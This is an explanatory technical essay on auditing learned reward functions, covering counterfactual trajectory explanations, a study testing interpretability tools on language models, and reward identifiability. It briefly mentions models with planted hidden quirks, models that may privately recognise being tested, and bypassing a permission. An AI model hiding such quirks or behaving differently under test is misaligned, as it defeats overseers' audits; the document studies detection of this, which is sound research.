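
$$\text{State importance} = \sum_{a} \pi_\theta(a \mid s_n)\log \pi_\theta(a \mid s_n)$$

However, the printed formula has a minus sign in front of the sum, which makes it ordinary entropy. In a state with four possible actions, the entropy is 0.17 if the policy chooses one action 97% of the time and each of the others 1% of the time, and 1.39 if it chooses all four equally often. Maximising the printed formula would select the states where the policy chooses most evenly among actions, the opposite of what the text describes. The minus sign is probably a writing error, but the published description doesn't specify which version the experiments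 used.

Realisticness is meant to favour counterfactuals that a policy trained on the reward function would be likely to produce. Such a policy seeks high rewards, so the method uses reward as a stand-in for likelihood:

$$\text{Realisticness} = \bar r_{cf} - \bar r_{org}$$

This is the same difference as in validity, but it keeps its sign. It is −2.67 in the illustration and would be +2.67 if the rescue were the counterfactual and the extinguisher the original.

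Sparsity usually means changing only a few features so that the comparison is easier to follow. For CTEs it means keeping both stretches short by minimising $|t_{org}| + |t_{cf}|$, which is 6 in the illustration.

### Combining the criteria

The raw scores have different units, so Wehner and colleagues rescale each to run from 0 to 1 before adding them up. If $c_i$ is the score on criterion $i$, and $\omega_i$ is the weight of that criterion, the quality value of a CTE is

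$$\rho = \sum_{i=1}^{6} \omega_i\,\frac{c_i - \min_i}{\max_i - \min_i}$$

with the scales for distance and length reversed, so that similar and short stretches score high. Nobody knows the true minimum and maximum of each criterion in advance. The procedure starts with 0 and 1, generates 20 CTEs with random weights, widens the range if any score falls outside it, and repeats until the ranges stop changing. (The printed rule for updating the minimum keeps the larger of the old and new values. This must be another slip, because realisticness can be negative.)

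The right weights depend on the reader. Wehner and colleagues suggest a calibration phase that generates CTEs with many random sets of weights, tests how much a particular reader learns from the CTEs each set produces, and keeps the best set. They tried 30 sets with a neural network as the reader and adopted one that gives 0.98 each to validity and proximity and 0.30 to realisticness.

Even with these weights, the sum favours upward counterfactuals. Suppose the largest possible difference in average reward is the same in both directions. The realisticness scale is then twice as wide as the validity scale because it includes negative values, so each point of difference counts half as much on it. If the difference is expressed as a fraction of its maximum, validity and realisticness together contribute $0.98 + 0.15 = 1.13$ times that fraction for an upward CTE. For a downward one they partly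 cancel, contributing $0.98 - 0.15 = 0.83$ times the fraction. An upward difference thus counts about a third more than a downward difference of the same size, and with equal weights it would count three times as much.

### Searching for the best pair

Monte Carlo Trajectory Optimization (MCTO) adapts Monte Carlo tree search, a technique that game-playing programs use to choose moves. These programs play out a sample of the possible continuations, since there are too many to examine them all, and spend more time on moves that have led to good results. MCTO scores each trial by the quality value of the finished counterfactual trajectory explanation (CTE). Besides the agent's normal actions, the search can choose an extra action that ends the trajectory.

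From a given starting state, MCTO repeats four steps:

1. Selection. Starting from the current state, the search moves through the continuations it has already tried until it reaches one with untried actions. At each branch it prefers actions that have led to good CTEs and actions it has rarely tested.
2. Expansion. It adds an untried action.
3. Simulation. It continues with random actions, with a 35% chance of ending the stretch at each step, and calculates $\rho$ for the resulting CTE.
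4. Back-propagation. It uses this value to update the estimates for all the actions that led there.

The selection rule, which Wehner takes from standard tree search, chooses the action $a$ with the highest value of

$$Q(s,a) + 2C_p\sqrt{\frac{2\ln N(s)}{N(s,a)}}$$

where $Q(s,a)$ is the average quality value after taking $a$ at point $s$, $N(s)$ is the number of visits to that point and $N(s,a)$ is the number of times the search has tried $a$ there. The constant $C_p$ sets how strongly the rule favours rarely tested actions. Suppose that $2C_p = 1$ and the search has visited a point ten times. An action with an average of 1.4 over six trials scores 2.28, while an action with 1.2 from a single trial scores 3.35. The search tries the second action next, because one trial is weak evidence that it is worse.

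After ten rounds, MCTO takes the action with the highest estimate and begins again from the next step, until it chooses to end the stretch. The original is the part of the recorded run that starts in the same state and has the same length. MCTO repeats this process from every state in the run and returns the CTE with the highest quality value. To save time, it ignores actions that the policy would almost never take, with a probability of 0.003 or less. (An appendix gives this threshold as 0.03, but the tests found no significant difference between thresholds.)

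Ten rounds is a small search, just enough to try each action once if interacting with each of the four neighbouring cells counts as a separate action. The agent then has nine actions, plus the one that ends the stretch. Wehner and colleagues found that more rounds improved the quality value only slightly, while the running time rose roughly in proportion. Trying more starting states helped more clearly, though with diminishing returns. MCTO's success therefore probably comes more from choosing a good starting state than from planning what happens afterwards.

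The second algorithm, Deviate and Continue (DaC), is simpler. From each state in the original run, it samples actions from the policy until one leads to a different next state. It makes three such deviations and then follows the policy normally, with a 55% chance of ending at each step. It also keeps the CTE with the highest quality value. DaC doesn't use the scores of earlier attempts to guide later ones, which Wehner considers its main weakness.

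The random baseline picks one starting state and takes random actions, with a 15% chance of ending at each step. The thesis gives 32.5%, but its reported average length of 7.41 steps fits 15% much better, since the higher chance would end most trajectories after three or four steps.

### What the algorithms produced

Wehner and colleagues compared the algorithms by generating 1,000 CTEs with each. They drew new random weights for every CTE so that the comparison would not depend on one choice of weights.

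| | MCTO | DaC | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average quality value | 1.44 | 1.32 | 1.10 |
| Standard deviation of quality value | 0.47 | 0.49 | 0.37 |
| Seconds per explanation | 14.86 | 5.46 | 0.04 |
| Average length in steps | 2.76 | 4.96 | 7.41 |
| Average starting step, out of 75 | 20.96 | 20.45 | 42.58 |

The criteria's random weights, each between 0 and 1, add up to 3 on average, so a CTE that was perfect on every criterion would have an average quality value of 3. MCTO reaches about half of that. Its lead over DaC is statistically significant but small, about a quarter of a standard deviation. The lead comes mostly from realisticness, meaning that MCTO is better at finding counterfactuals that earn more reward than the original. DaC scores slightly better on validity and state importance.

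The algorithms' designs partly explain the lengths of their counterfactuals. DaC always makes three deviations, so it cannot produce the very short counterfactuals that score best on sparsity, whereas MCTO can stop at any point. Both algorithms tend to start their counterfactuals in the first third of the run. Wehner and colleagues attribute this to larger swings in reward early on, when more people still need rescuing.

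The random baseline is weak because it accepts the first candidate it generates, while both algorithms choose the best of about 70. The random method could generate more than 100 candidates in the time DaC takes to produce one explanation, and several hundred in the time MCTO takes. Choosing the best of those would make the comparison fairer and might narrow the gap. Wehner also calls the comparison unfair, because MCTO searches much more thoroughly than the others, and recommends testing MCTO against other optimisation methods.

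No CTE can do well on every criterion, because the criteria conflict. Among the candidates that DaC considered, higher validity tended to come with lower proximity, diversity and sparsity. This is probably because a rescue is more likely to appear in only one of the two stretches when they are longer and differ more. Diversity also conflicted with sparsity and state importance, while validity and state importance tended to rise together.

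Wehner and colleagues then measured which criteria had the most influence on DaC's final choice, again over 1,000 random sets of weights.

| Criterion | Share of candidates the chosen CTE beats | Score relative to the best candidate | Correlation with quality value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validity | 79.6% | 0.61 | 0.34 |
| Proximity | 55.7% | 0.90 | 0.25 |
| Diversity | 36.6% | 0.37 | −0.10 |
| State importance | 82.7% | 0.60 | 0.32 |
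| Realisticness | 69.7% | 0.90 | 0.12 |
| Sparsity | 52.9% | 0.92 | 0.18 |

The six criteria had equal weights on average, but their influence was far from equal, in large part because of the rescaling. A few very long stretches extend the scale for sparsity, so most candidates score close to 1 on it and differ very little. Scores for validity and state importance are more spread out, so they affect the sum more. Setting all the weights to the same value therefore still gives priority to large reward differences and critical states.

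The chosen CTE did worst on diversity, where it beat only 36.6% of the other candidates. A candidate picked at random would beat about half, so optimising the quality value made the explanations less varied than random selection would have. Rescaling is again part of the reason. The first few CTEs can differ from earlier ones by many steps in starting time, which widens the scale. After several hundred CTEs, nearly every starting time is close to an earlier one, and the remaining differences are tiny on that scale. The bonus for the less common direction, which is never more than 1, shrinks too, so it can do little to offset the preference for upward counterfactuals.

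### What the method needs and what it leaves out

Generating each candidate requires resetting the environment to an earlier state and trying different actions, which is possible in a simulated building but not with a car on a real road. The distance measure is another obstacle because it works only for this gridworld. Wehner and colleagues chose its weights of 1.5, 0.5 and 1 by trying different values and judging whether the results matched their own sense of similarity. Anyone applying the method elsewhere has to decide again which differences matter. If the measure ignores something the reward depends on, two trajectory segments can count as close even though they differ in that respect.

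The method also relies on a trained policy, which supplies the original runs, rules out unlikely actions in MCTO and chooses the actions in DaC. Wehner points out that the explanations therefore stay close to what that policy does, and that nobody can use the method to inspect the reward function before training an agent on it, which is a drawback when a badly trained agent could cause harm.

Restricting counterfactuals to possible actions also limits what they can explain. In the dashboard-light example, the car cannot brake with the light off, so a CTE can show that the reward rises when the car brakes, but not whether the braking or the light causes the rise. Michaud and colleagues could test such a case because they edited inputs by hand.

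The most important limitation for an auditor is that the algorithms select which examples to show. From about 70 candidates per run, they keep the one with the best mix of a large reward difference, a high-scoring counterfactual and a critical starting state. A reader who takes these examples as typical will overestimate how much a change in behaviour usually affects the reward. The examples also show too little of the later part of each run. Selection is useful because a random pair may show two uneventful stretches with almost the same reward, but it is better suited to learning what the function rewards most strongly than to finding its errors.

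A pair with a small reward difference can reveal an error that an auditor needs to see. Suppose the learned function gives 3 points per step at the extinguisher instead of 1, the error that made the agent in the previous section leave a person in the fire. A CTE comparing three steps at the extinguisher with a three-step rescue would show average rewards of 3 and 3.33. An auditor who thinks a rescue should be worth far more would be alarmed by how close these are. But the pair's validity is 0.33, compared with 2.33 under the correct reward function, so the error also makes the search less likely to show the pair that reveals it. An auditor could reduce this risk by also looking at some unselected pairs, which take only 0.04 seconds each to generate.

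## How much readers learn from explanations

Wehner and colleagues conclude that CTEs are informative but don't lead to a perfect understanding. They base this on an experiment in which a neural network, which they call a proxy-human model, takes the place of a human reader.

### The proxy-human experiment

Wehner and colleagues trained an agent on the true rewards of the burning building and recorded 1,000 of its runs. They used these runs as expert demonstrations for adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, which produced the learned reward function and a new policy. They then recorded 1,000 runs of the new policy, and each of the three generators (MCTO, DaC and the random baseline) produced one CTE from every run. They used 800 of each generator's CTEs for training and 200 for testing.

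The stretches in a CTE vary in length, but the network needs an input of fixed size, so the researchers described each stretch with 46 hand-picked numbers. These include how many people the agent rescued, how many steps it spent at the extinguisher, its average distance from the nearest person and how often it moved towards that person. Most are totals or averages over the whole stretch. The network receives the 92 numbers for both stretches together.

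It learns two tasks at the same time. In the single task, it predicts the average reward of each stretch. If $M_\phi$ is the network's prediction, the loss for one CTE is

$$L_{single} = \big(M_\phi(t_{org}) - \bar r_{org}\big)^2 + \big(M_\phi(t_{cf}) - \bar r_{cf}\big)^2$$

In the contrastive task, it predicts the difference between the two rewards:

$$L_{contrastive} = \Big[\big(M_\phi(t_{org}) - M_\phi(t_{cf})\big) - \big(\bar r_{org} - \bar r_{cf}\big)\Big]^2$$

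In the earlier example, the rescue had an average reward of 3.33 and the extinguisher 0.67. A network that predicts 4.33 and 1.67 is too high by 1 on both, so its single loss is 2, but its contrastive loss is 0 because the difference between the two predictions is right. If it predicts 4.33 and −0.33, the single loss is still 2 and the contrastive loss is 4. Wehner and colleagues added the contrastive task because people learn from counterfactuals largely by comparing outcomes, and they wanted the network to learn similarly.

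They scored the networks by Pearson correlation, which measures how closely two sets of numbers follow a straight line. Adding a constant to every prediction, or multiplying them all by a positive number, leaves the correlation unchanged. This suits reward functions, because the best behaviour in this building stays the same if every reward doubles or rises by 5. But it also means a network can score well while getting the size of the rewards wrong.

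Wehner's thesis reports scores on two kinds of test set. One contains 200 new CTEs from the generator that produced the network's training data, and the other combines the test CTEs of all three generators, 600 in total. Wehner prefers the combined set for comparing generators, because one generator's CTEs may be easier to predict than another's without being more informative.

### What the networks could predict

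The thesis reports that the networks reached a correlation of 0.95 or more on new CTEs from their own generator, for every generator and on both tasks. Their scores were much lower on the combined set, though some of the reported drops imply starting scores slightly below 0.95.

| Source of the training CTEs | Contrastive task | Single task | Variance left unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCTO | 0.59 | 0.60 | 65% and 64% |
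| DaC | 0.53 | 0.51 | 72% and 74% |
| Random | 0.15 | 0.31 | 98% and 90% |

The last column comes from squaring $r$, the correlation between predictions and rewards. The result, $r^2$, is the share of the variance in rewards that a straight-line fit to the predictions accounts for. Even the best network, with $r = 0.60$, has an $r^2$ of only 0.36, so the straight-line fit leaves 64% of the variance unexplained. A curved fit might account for some of that.

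A correlation of 0.60 is therefore weaker than it may seem. Always guessing the average reward would produce errors about as large as the spread of the rewards. Even after the best linear rescaling, the network's errors are $\sqrt{0.64} = 0.8$ times that spread, only 20% smaller. If rewards and predictions both followed a bell curve, a network with a correlation of 0.60 would correctly pick the higher-rewarded of two stretches about 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and about 90% for a network at 0.95.

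The three generators rank in the same order on informativeness as on the quality value, which Wehner and colleagues take as evidence that optimising for the six criteria makes explanations more informative. The comparison somewhat favours MCTO and DaC, because both used the weights that had given the most informative CTEs among 30 sets of weights, while the random generator has no weights to tune. Still, the gap between 0.60 and 0.31 is large, and the difference between MCTO and DaC is statistically significant.

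The experiment does not establish that contrasting pairs teach more than single trajectories, since all three generators it compared produce pairs. Wehner and colleagues left out earlier methods for explaining reward functions because those did not fit their setup. The closest evidence is a test in the thesis that varied the weight of the contrastive task relative to the single task from one eighth to about 40. Performance showed no trend. Wehner reads this as a sign that the two tasks support each other. But the result would look the same if the contrastive task added nothing, because a network that can predict both rewards can do the contrastive task by subtracting one from the other.

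### Why the score stopped at 0.60

Wehner and colleagues suggest four possible reasons for the shortfall. The network may have had too few examples, the 46 numbers may leave out details that affect the reward, or the CTEs may cover too few of the situations that can arise. The reward function is also noisy, often giving different rewards to situations that look alike. The thesis adds that the network may have learned imperfectly, and that CTEs may be unable to convey everything about a reward function.

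The thesis reports scores of 0.95, omitted from the later paper, that help to choose between these reasons. The combined test set has three parts, one from each generator. For each part, a network trained on 800 CTEs from the same generator predicts the rewards almost perfectly, with the same 46 numbers as input and the same reward function to learn. So 800 examples are enough, at least for a single generator. Within each part, the 46 numbers also keep most of the information needed to predict rewards, and the reward function is regular enough to learn. If too few examples, lost information or an irregular reward function were the main cause on its own, these networks should have predicted poorly too.

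That leaves coverage as the most likely explanation. MCTO's stretches are much shorter than the random ones and start earlier in the run, so a network trained on one kind has had few examples resembling the other. Its score on the unfamiliar CTEs alone is probably below 0.60, because a third of the combined set comes from the generator it trained on.

However, the experiment cannot fully separate thin coverage from lost detail, because the two can act together. Suppose the reward function gives a larger reward for a rescue close to the extinguisher. The network's input includes the average distance from the extinguisher over the stretch, but not the distance at the moment of the rescue. In a stretch of two or three steps, the two distances are almost the same, so a network trained on MCTO's CTEs predicts well from the average. In a stretch of ten steps, they can differ a lot, and predicting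 from the average fails. The missing detail causes the error, but the error appears only in longer stretches.

Training one network on CTEs from all three generators would help to distinguish between coverage and lost detail. A score near 0.95 on the combined set would suggest coverage, and a much lower score would suggest lost detail. Wehner checked whether 46 numbers were too many by fitting a linear model with only the most useful ones. Its error fell from 0.469 with 10 numbers to 0.216 with 40, and stayed there with all 46. The extra numbers therefore do no harm, but the check cannot detect what all 46 leave out.

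The 0.60 is also specific to this test set. The same networks score 0.95 or 0.60 depending on which CTEs they have to predict, and the combined set is only a mixture of what three generators produce. Wehner says an ideal test set would cover most of the situations the reward function could face. An auditor would care most about the situations the next agent will seek out, and none of the three generators is designed to produce those. Wehner and colleagues also tested only one learned reward function in one small building, and they expect good coverage to be harder to achieve in a larger environment.

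### Which explanations taught the most

Wehner and colleagues tested which criteria make CTEs informative. They used MCTO to generate 30 collections of 1,000 CTEs, each collection with a different random set of weights on the criteria. They trained ten networks on each collection and tested them on CTEs from all 30. Then they checked whether networks learned more from collections generated with more weight on a given criterion.

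Validity, the size of the reward difference, correlated most strongly with informativeness on both tasks. Realisticness, proximity, diversity and state importance correlated moderately, while sparsity had almost no correlation or a negative one. With only 30 collections, a correlation must exceed about 0.36 to be statistically significant at the 5% level, so the order of the four moderate correlations is unreliable.

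Wehner and colleagues suggest that validity helps because larger reward differences give the network a wider range of rewards to learn from, much as a slope is easier to estimate from points that lie far apart. But favoring large differences also steers the search away from pairs like the one in the previous section, where an overvalued extinguisher scored almost as well as a rescue. Validity can therefore make a particular fault harder to see, even though it is the criterion that helps most with predicting rewards in general.

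The table shows the sets of weights that taught the networks the most and the least.

| Generator and task | Validity | Proximity | Diversity | State importance | Realisticness | Sparsity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCTO, contrastive, best | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.30 | 0.85 |
| MCTO, contrastive, worst | 0.13 | 0.21 | 0.49 | 0.94 | 0.05 | 0.75 |
| DaC, contrastive, best | 0.90 | 0.66 | 0.41 | 0.59 | 0.12 | 0.99 |
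| DaC, contrastive, worst | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.89 | 0.92 | 0.35 | 0.58 |
| Both, single, best | 0.88 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.67 | 0.64 | 0.66 |

In the main text, Wehner and colleagues claim that one set of weights was best for both generators and speculate that the right priorities depend on the reader rather than on the generator. The appendix, from which these figures come, contradicts this. The two generators have the same best set only on the single task. Their best sets differ on the contrastive task, and their worst sets differ on both tasks. High validity is the only clear pattern among the best sets. The high weight for sparsity in the best contrastive sets may be a fluke, as Wehner and colleagues say, because sparsity showed no benefit across the 30 collections.

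Three of the four worst sets give state importance a weight above 0.9, which is odd for a criterion meant to pick out critical moments. The code may have contained the same sign error as the printed formula, or these sets may have done badly because a high weight on any one criterion leaves less influence for validity, which is low in all three sets.

The results also depend on the reader. When Wehner and colleagues replaced the neural network with a linear model, DaC's explanations became more informative than MCTO's, although the random ones still came last on the combined set. This weakens the claim that MCTO is the best generator and suggests that a ranking obtained with a neural network may not hold for people. The paper reports correlations of 0.1 to 0.4 for the linear model, but the thesis reports 0.38 to 0.60 on the combined set. If the thesis is right, the best linear model did about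 as well as the best neural network on that set, which would leave little reason to think the network had learned anything more complex that carries over to other generators' CTEs.

### Tests on people

Wehner and colleagues state that their experiment does not prove that CTEs are informative to humans. A person could not study 800 CTEs and would not reduce each one to 46 numbers. But people usually need fewer examples than a neural network, and they have prior knowledge. Anyone told that the building is on fire will expect rescues to earn a reward, whereas the network has to learn this from the data.

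The thesis reports that Wehner and a few test subjects noticed two faults in the learned reward function when they looked at CTEs. In some situations it gave no positive reward for using the extinguisher, although the true reward is 1 per step. It also often gave a higher reward when the agent stood on a person's cell, which had no apparent benefit, since the agent can rescue people only from a neighbouring cell. Both faults suggest what to show in the next round of demonstrations. This evidence is anecdotal, and the researchers knew the true reward function, which makes faults much easier to spot. But auditors want explanations so they can find faults, and the correlation scores don't measure whether explanations help with that.

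Wehner also outlines a user study with the comparison that the network experiment lacks. One group would see CTEs and another would see twice as many single trajectories with their rewards, so that both saw the same number of trajectories. A third group could receive attributions. Participants might then predict rewards for new trajectories, pick out the function they had studied from several others, or look for a fault the researchers had planted, which is the closest of the three tasks to an audit.

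Lindsay Sanneman and Julie Shah have tested reward explanations on people. Their papers *Explaining Reward Functions to Humans for Better Human-Robot Collaboration* (2021) and *An Empirical Study of Reward Explanations with Human-Robot Interaction Applications* (2022) examine how well simple explanation techniques work and how much mental workload they require. Wehner and colleagues point out that these techniques apply only to linear reward functions, which are weighted sums of features, for instance ten times the number of rescues plus the number of steps at the extinguisher. A complete explanation of such a function fits on one line, so the difficulty for readers is understanding and using it. A neural network has no such list of feature weights to show, so readers have to generalise from examples.

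Workload matters for CTEs too. Sparsity, which keeps the stretches short, helped the neural network little. Wehner and colleagues warn against concluding that it wouldn't help people, who can reason about only a few features at once, while a network can weigh dozens. The criteria could easily rank in the opposite order in a user study.

Frost and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Policies through Counterfactual Trajectories*, tested a related method meant to help users understand how an agent behaves in situations unlike those it trained on. Users did better on only one of two tasks. This is some evidence that people can learn from counterfactual trajectories, but it concerns an agent's policy, not its reward function. Someone who can predict where an agent will go may still not know which features of the situation earn it a reward.

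### The same standard applied to language models

*Would this change your answer?* (August 2026) is a large study of explanations of language models. In it, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues describe CHIVE, a system they developed in a research fellowship programme run by the AI company Anthropic. They judge an explanation by counterfactual simulatability, meaning whether it helps someone predict what a model will do when the input changes. This is close to Wehner and colleagues' definition of understanding, except that the reader predicts behaviour rather than rewards. The study also included a reader who received no explanation.

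CHIVE starts with real conversations between users and chatbots. It runs the model under study 30 times on each prompt, and a second language model reads the responses and picks out unexpected behaviour. An automated investigator then edits the prompt in various ways, runs the model 30 times on each version and records how often the behaviour still occurs. Finally, another model judges how well these experiments support the investigator's explanation.

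In one case, the language model Gemma-3-27B had to explain a script containing the function randomNum, whose parameters were named max and min. The function adds min to a random number below max, so randomNum(10, 2) returns values from 2 to 11. In 26 of 30 responses, Gemma treated max as the upper limit. When the investigator renamed the parameters a and b and changed nothing else, Gemma made this error in only 1 of 30 responses.

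The researchers turned such experiments into claims for readers to judge true or false, each stating that a particular edit would change how often a behaviour occurs by at least 30 percentage points. They labelled a claim true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15, and discarded those in between. The false claims are plausible because each comes from an edit the investigator thought worth trying. For Gemma, this left 1,294 claims, roughly half of them true.

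The reader in the main experiments was another language model, Claude Opus 4.8. In the baseline condition, it saw only the conversation and the claim, and estimated the probability that the claim was true. In the other conditions, it could also consult one of three tools up to five times. All three read activations, the numbers inside the model as it processes text:

- An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations.
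- A natural-language autoencoder describes an activation in words.
- A sparse autoencoder breaks an activation down into a small number of features, each with a short label.

None of the tools improved the reader's performance, which Karvonen and colleagues measured by AUROC, the probability that the reader gives a randomly chosen true claim a higher estimate than a randomly chosen false one. Across different numbers of tool calls and amounts of text examined, access to a tool changed AUROC by between −0.012 and +0.004, and every 95% confidence interval included zero. Results were similar for a second studied model and for two other readers, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The researchers also had Claude Fable 5 spend a night trying to improve the prompts and settings for each tool, without success.

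The reader made some use of the tools. In the randomNum case, the natural-language autoencoder's output described the model as probably generating a random integer between min and max, which helped the reader see that the names were the cause. But other outputs missed the relevant information or misled the reader, which cancelled out the gains. The outputs usually described both the feature that the edit would change and the behaviour, which the reader could mostly see in the conversation anyway, but they almost never connected the two. The natural-language autoencoder's output included an explicit causal link for only 0.6% of the claims whose edit did change the behaviour.

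All three tools had helped in earlier tests, in which an auditor had to find a hidden quirk that researchers had trained into a model. Karvonen and colleagues think those tests were easier in one respect, because a planted quirk tends to show up as a concept that appears nowhere in the prompt, so an auditor can look for whatever seems out of place. An ordinary detail of the prompt, such as a parameter name, doesn't stand out in this way even when it is the cause.

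### How far the CHIVE result reaches

The researchers regard their evaluation as a proxy, because anyone who can run the model can answer its questions by editing the prompt, without a tool. The tools are most useful when such a check is impossible, for example to decide whether a model behaved well because it privately recognised that it was in a test. The behaviours in the study were also mostly simple, like a coding mistake or an odd choice in a short story. In a blog post on the study, Karvonen and colleagues say the tools may work better on more sophisticated behaviours.

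Karvonen and colleagues add that developers often use these tools to find out what a model believed, such as whether it saw bypassing a permission as legitimate. Identifying a belief differs from predicting the effect of an edit, but the finding is reassuring only if the model would have behaved differently had it believed otherwise. They conclude that causal claims based on these tools should count only as suggestive evidence. That seems fair, because the tools failed on questions with simple causes and clear answers, and there is little reason to trust them more on questions where nobody can check the answer.

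By design, the reader could not edit the prompt or alter the model's activations, since that would amount to running the experiment it was supposed to predict. The results therefore don't cover methods that intervene in this way. Nobody knows the highest achievable score either, because some effects may be impossible to predict without running the experiment.

The study also did not test counterfactual examples as explanations, so its negative result is not evidence against CTEs. It tested the tools' outputs, and the edited prompts and their measured effects supplied the right answers, much as the learned reward function did for Wehner and colleagues. Its comparison with what the reader could already predict is still relevant to CTEs. Wehner and colleagues' network knew nothing before it saw the CTEs, so anything it could predict afterwards counted in the CTEs' favour. Claude Opus 4.8 already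 understood code, stories and the habits of chatbots, and a tool had to improve on that. A person who audits a reward function also starts with some idea of what it should reward. To measure what CTEs add for such a person, a study would have to compare their predictions with those of somebody who had seen only a description of the task, and 0.60 does not measure that difference.

Karvonen and colleagues also trained models to explain their own behaviour, using the investigators' written explanations as examples. They then tested whether other language models predicted the effects of edits more accurately when given the trained models' new explanations. Weaker models did, but stronger models became less accurate, because the explanations confidently described specific counterfactuals and were often wrong.

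## Why examples leave a reward function undetermined

Even a reader who made no mistakes could misjudge a reward function after studying counterfactual trajectory explanations (CTEs), because different functions can produce the same explanations. The networks in the previous section reached a correlation of at most 0.60, but better readers might have done better. To see how much any reader could learn, we can treat explanations as data about the reward function and work out what they determine about it.

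### Two equations per explanation

Each half of a CTE gives the average reward of a known stretch, which is one linear equation in the unknown rewards. Suppose that rewards depend only on the state. The original passes through $s_0$, $s_1$ and $s_2$ with an average of 4, and the counterfactual passes through $s_0$, $s_3$ and $s_4$ with an average of 2. Multiplying by the three steps gives

$$R(s_0) + R(s_1) + R(s_2) = 12, \qquad R(s_0) + R(s_3) + R(s_4) = 6$$

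These are two equations with five unknowns. Both of the following functions satisfy them.

| | $s_0$ | $s_1$ | $s_2$ | $s_3$ | $s_4$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function A | 0 | 0 | 12 | 0 | 6 |
| Function B | 6 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The explanation fits both functions, and an agent that could only choose between the two routes would take the first under either. But if the agent can also stand still and collect the same state's reward again, it will go to $s_2$ and stay there under function A, but remain at $s_0$ or $s_1$ under function B.

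Infinitely many other functions fit too, since we can pick any values for $s_0$, $s_1$ and $s_3$ and solve for the rest. More CTEs help only if their equations don't follow from earlier ones. Another CTE over the same two routes would add no information. The averages for $s_0$ alone, for $s_0$ followed by $s_1$, and for $s_0$ followed by $s_3$ would determine all five rewards.

### What unlimited data would settle

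A reward function is partially identifiable if several functions fit the data equally well. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out how far this problem extends for common kinds of data. They treat a data source as a function $f$ that turns a reward function into data. If $f(R_1) = f(R_2)$, no amount of data from that source can distinguish $R_1$ from $R_2$. The invariance partition of $f$ groups together the reward functions that produce the same data. These groups describe the source's ambiguity, because a learner could end up with any function in the same group as the true one. In the example, $f$ turns a reward function into two averages, and functions A and B belong to the same group.

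The same idea applies to whatever people want to do with the reward function. Let $g$ turn a reward function into the desired result, such as the set of optimal policies. This use tolerates the ambiguity of $f$ if, for every pair of reward functions,

$$f(R_1) = f(R_2) \implies g(R_1) = g(R_2)$$

The ambiguity in the example does not matter for an agent that only picks one of the two routes, without discounting, because the totals of 12 and 6 decide its choice, but it does matter for an agent that can stand still.

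The table gives Skalse and colleagues' main results for a learner with unlimited data. A step is impossible if the environment never produces it, and unreachable if no run from a starting state can include it. "Noisy" comparisons follow the Bradley-Terry model, in which people make more mistakes when the two total rewards are close. The next part explains potential shaping.

| What the learner observes | What remains open |
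|---|---|
| Exact returns of all possible stretches | Rewards of impossible steps |
| Noisy comparisons of all possible stretches | Rewards of impossible steps |
| Error-free comparisons of all possible stretches | Rewards of impossible steps and the scale of all rewards; in some environments, more |
| Exact returns of all complete runs | Rewards of unreachable steps, and potential shaping with a potential of zero at every starting state |
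| Noisy comparisons of all complete runs | Rewards of unreachable steps, and potential shaping with the same potential at every starting state |
| The full policy of an agent that chooses better actions more often | All potential shaping, and how an action's reward divides among its possible next states |

CTEs come closest to the first row. That result holds because a single step is also a stretch, and its return is its reward. Since a CTE can be one step long, enough CTEs would reveal the reward of every step an agent can reach. For those steps, the number of explanations and the way the search selects them limit what the reader can learn.

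CTEs cannot reveal the rewards of impossible steps, so even a reader who saw every CTE could not tell whether a function rewards braking or the dashboard light that comes on with it. Generating CTEs in a simulator where the light sometimes fails would let the reader tell the two apart, because the car could then brake with the light off.

The second and third rows contain a surprise, which is that people who make mistakes can provide more information than people who don't. Suppose people compare a single step with an empty stretch, whose total is zero. If they prefer the step with probability $P$, its reward is

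$$R(s,a,s') = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{P}{1-P}$$

where $\beta$ measures how reliable they are. With $\beta = 1$, a preference of 73% means a reward of about 1. People who never made mistakes would prefer the step every time, which shows only that its reward is positive. Skalse and colleagues stress that this result depends on unlimited data and on people making mistakes in exactly the assumed pattern. It also needs comparisons between stretches of different lengths. If all clips are equally long, adding a constant to every reward changes both totals by the same amount, and nobody's answers reveal it.

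The last row concerns demonstrations, the kind of data used to learn the reward function that Wehner and colleagues explained. Suppose an action leads to one of two next states with equal probability. Rewards of 10 and 0 for the two outcomes average 5, as do rewards of 0 and 10 and rewards of −5 and 15. A demonstrator would make the same choices under all three pairs. If the first outcome becomes 90% likely in another environment, the averages become 9, 1 and −3. Skalse and colleagues prove that wherever the probabilities change, the action's expected reward could take any value. This result requires a reward that depends on the next state.

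This is also a reason to explain a learned reward function even when training went perfectly. The demonstrations are consistent with all three pairs, but the trained network contains only one, and an explanation that gives the reward of each outcome shows which one.

### Differences that do not affect behaviour

Potential shaping changes the rewards without changing which policies are best. It assigns each state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, its potential, and replaces the reward with

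$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Suppose $\gamma = 0.9$ and an agent travels from a start state through a middle state to an end state. The middle state has a potential of 10 and the others have zero. Entering the middle state adds $0.9 \times 10 - 0 = 9$, and leaving it adds $0.9 \times 0 - 10 = -10$. The second step is discounted by a factor of 0.9, so the discounted total is $9 - 0.9 \times 10 = 0$.

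Waiting in the middle state doesn't help the agent either. Each step there adds $9 - 10 = -1$, and if it stays forever, the discounted losses add up to 9 and cancel the initial gain. In general, shaping changes the discounted return of an $n$-step stretch by

$$\gamma^n\,\Phi(s_n) - \Phi(s_0)$$

because everything in between cancels. Over an endless run the first term shrinks to zero. The second depends only on where the agent starts, which it cannot influence. Potential shaping therefore leaves the ranking of policies unchanged in every environment. In a task that ends, this also requires the final states to have a potential of zero.

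A CTE shows a plain average, so the changes don't cancel. Passing through the middle state shifts the average of the two steps by $(9 - 10)/2 = -0.5$. The shift is much larger if the stretch ends in a state with a high potential. Suppose two stretches of two steps both earn nothing without shaping. The original ends beside a person, where the potential is 10, and the counterfactual ends where it is zero. The CTE shows averages of 4.5 and 0, and a reader would reasonably conclude that the function rewards approaching people. But the added points are offset by a later subtraction, so the best policies are the same as before.

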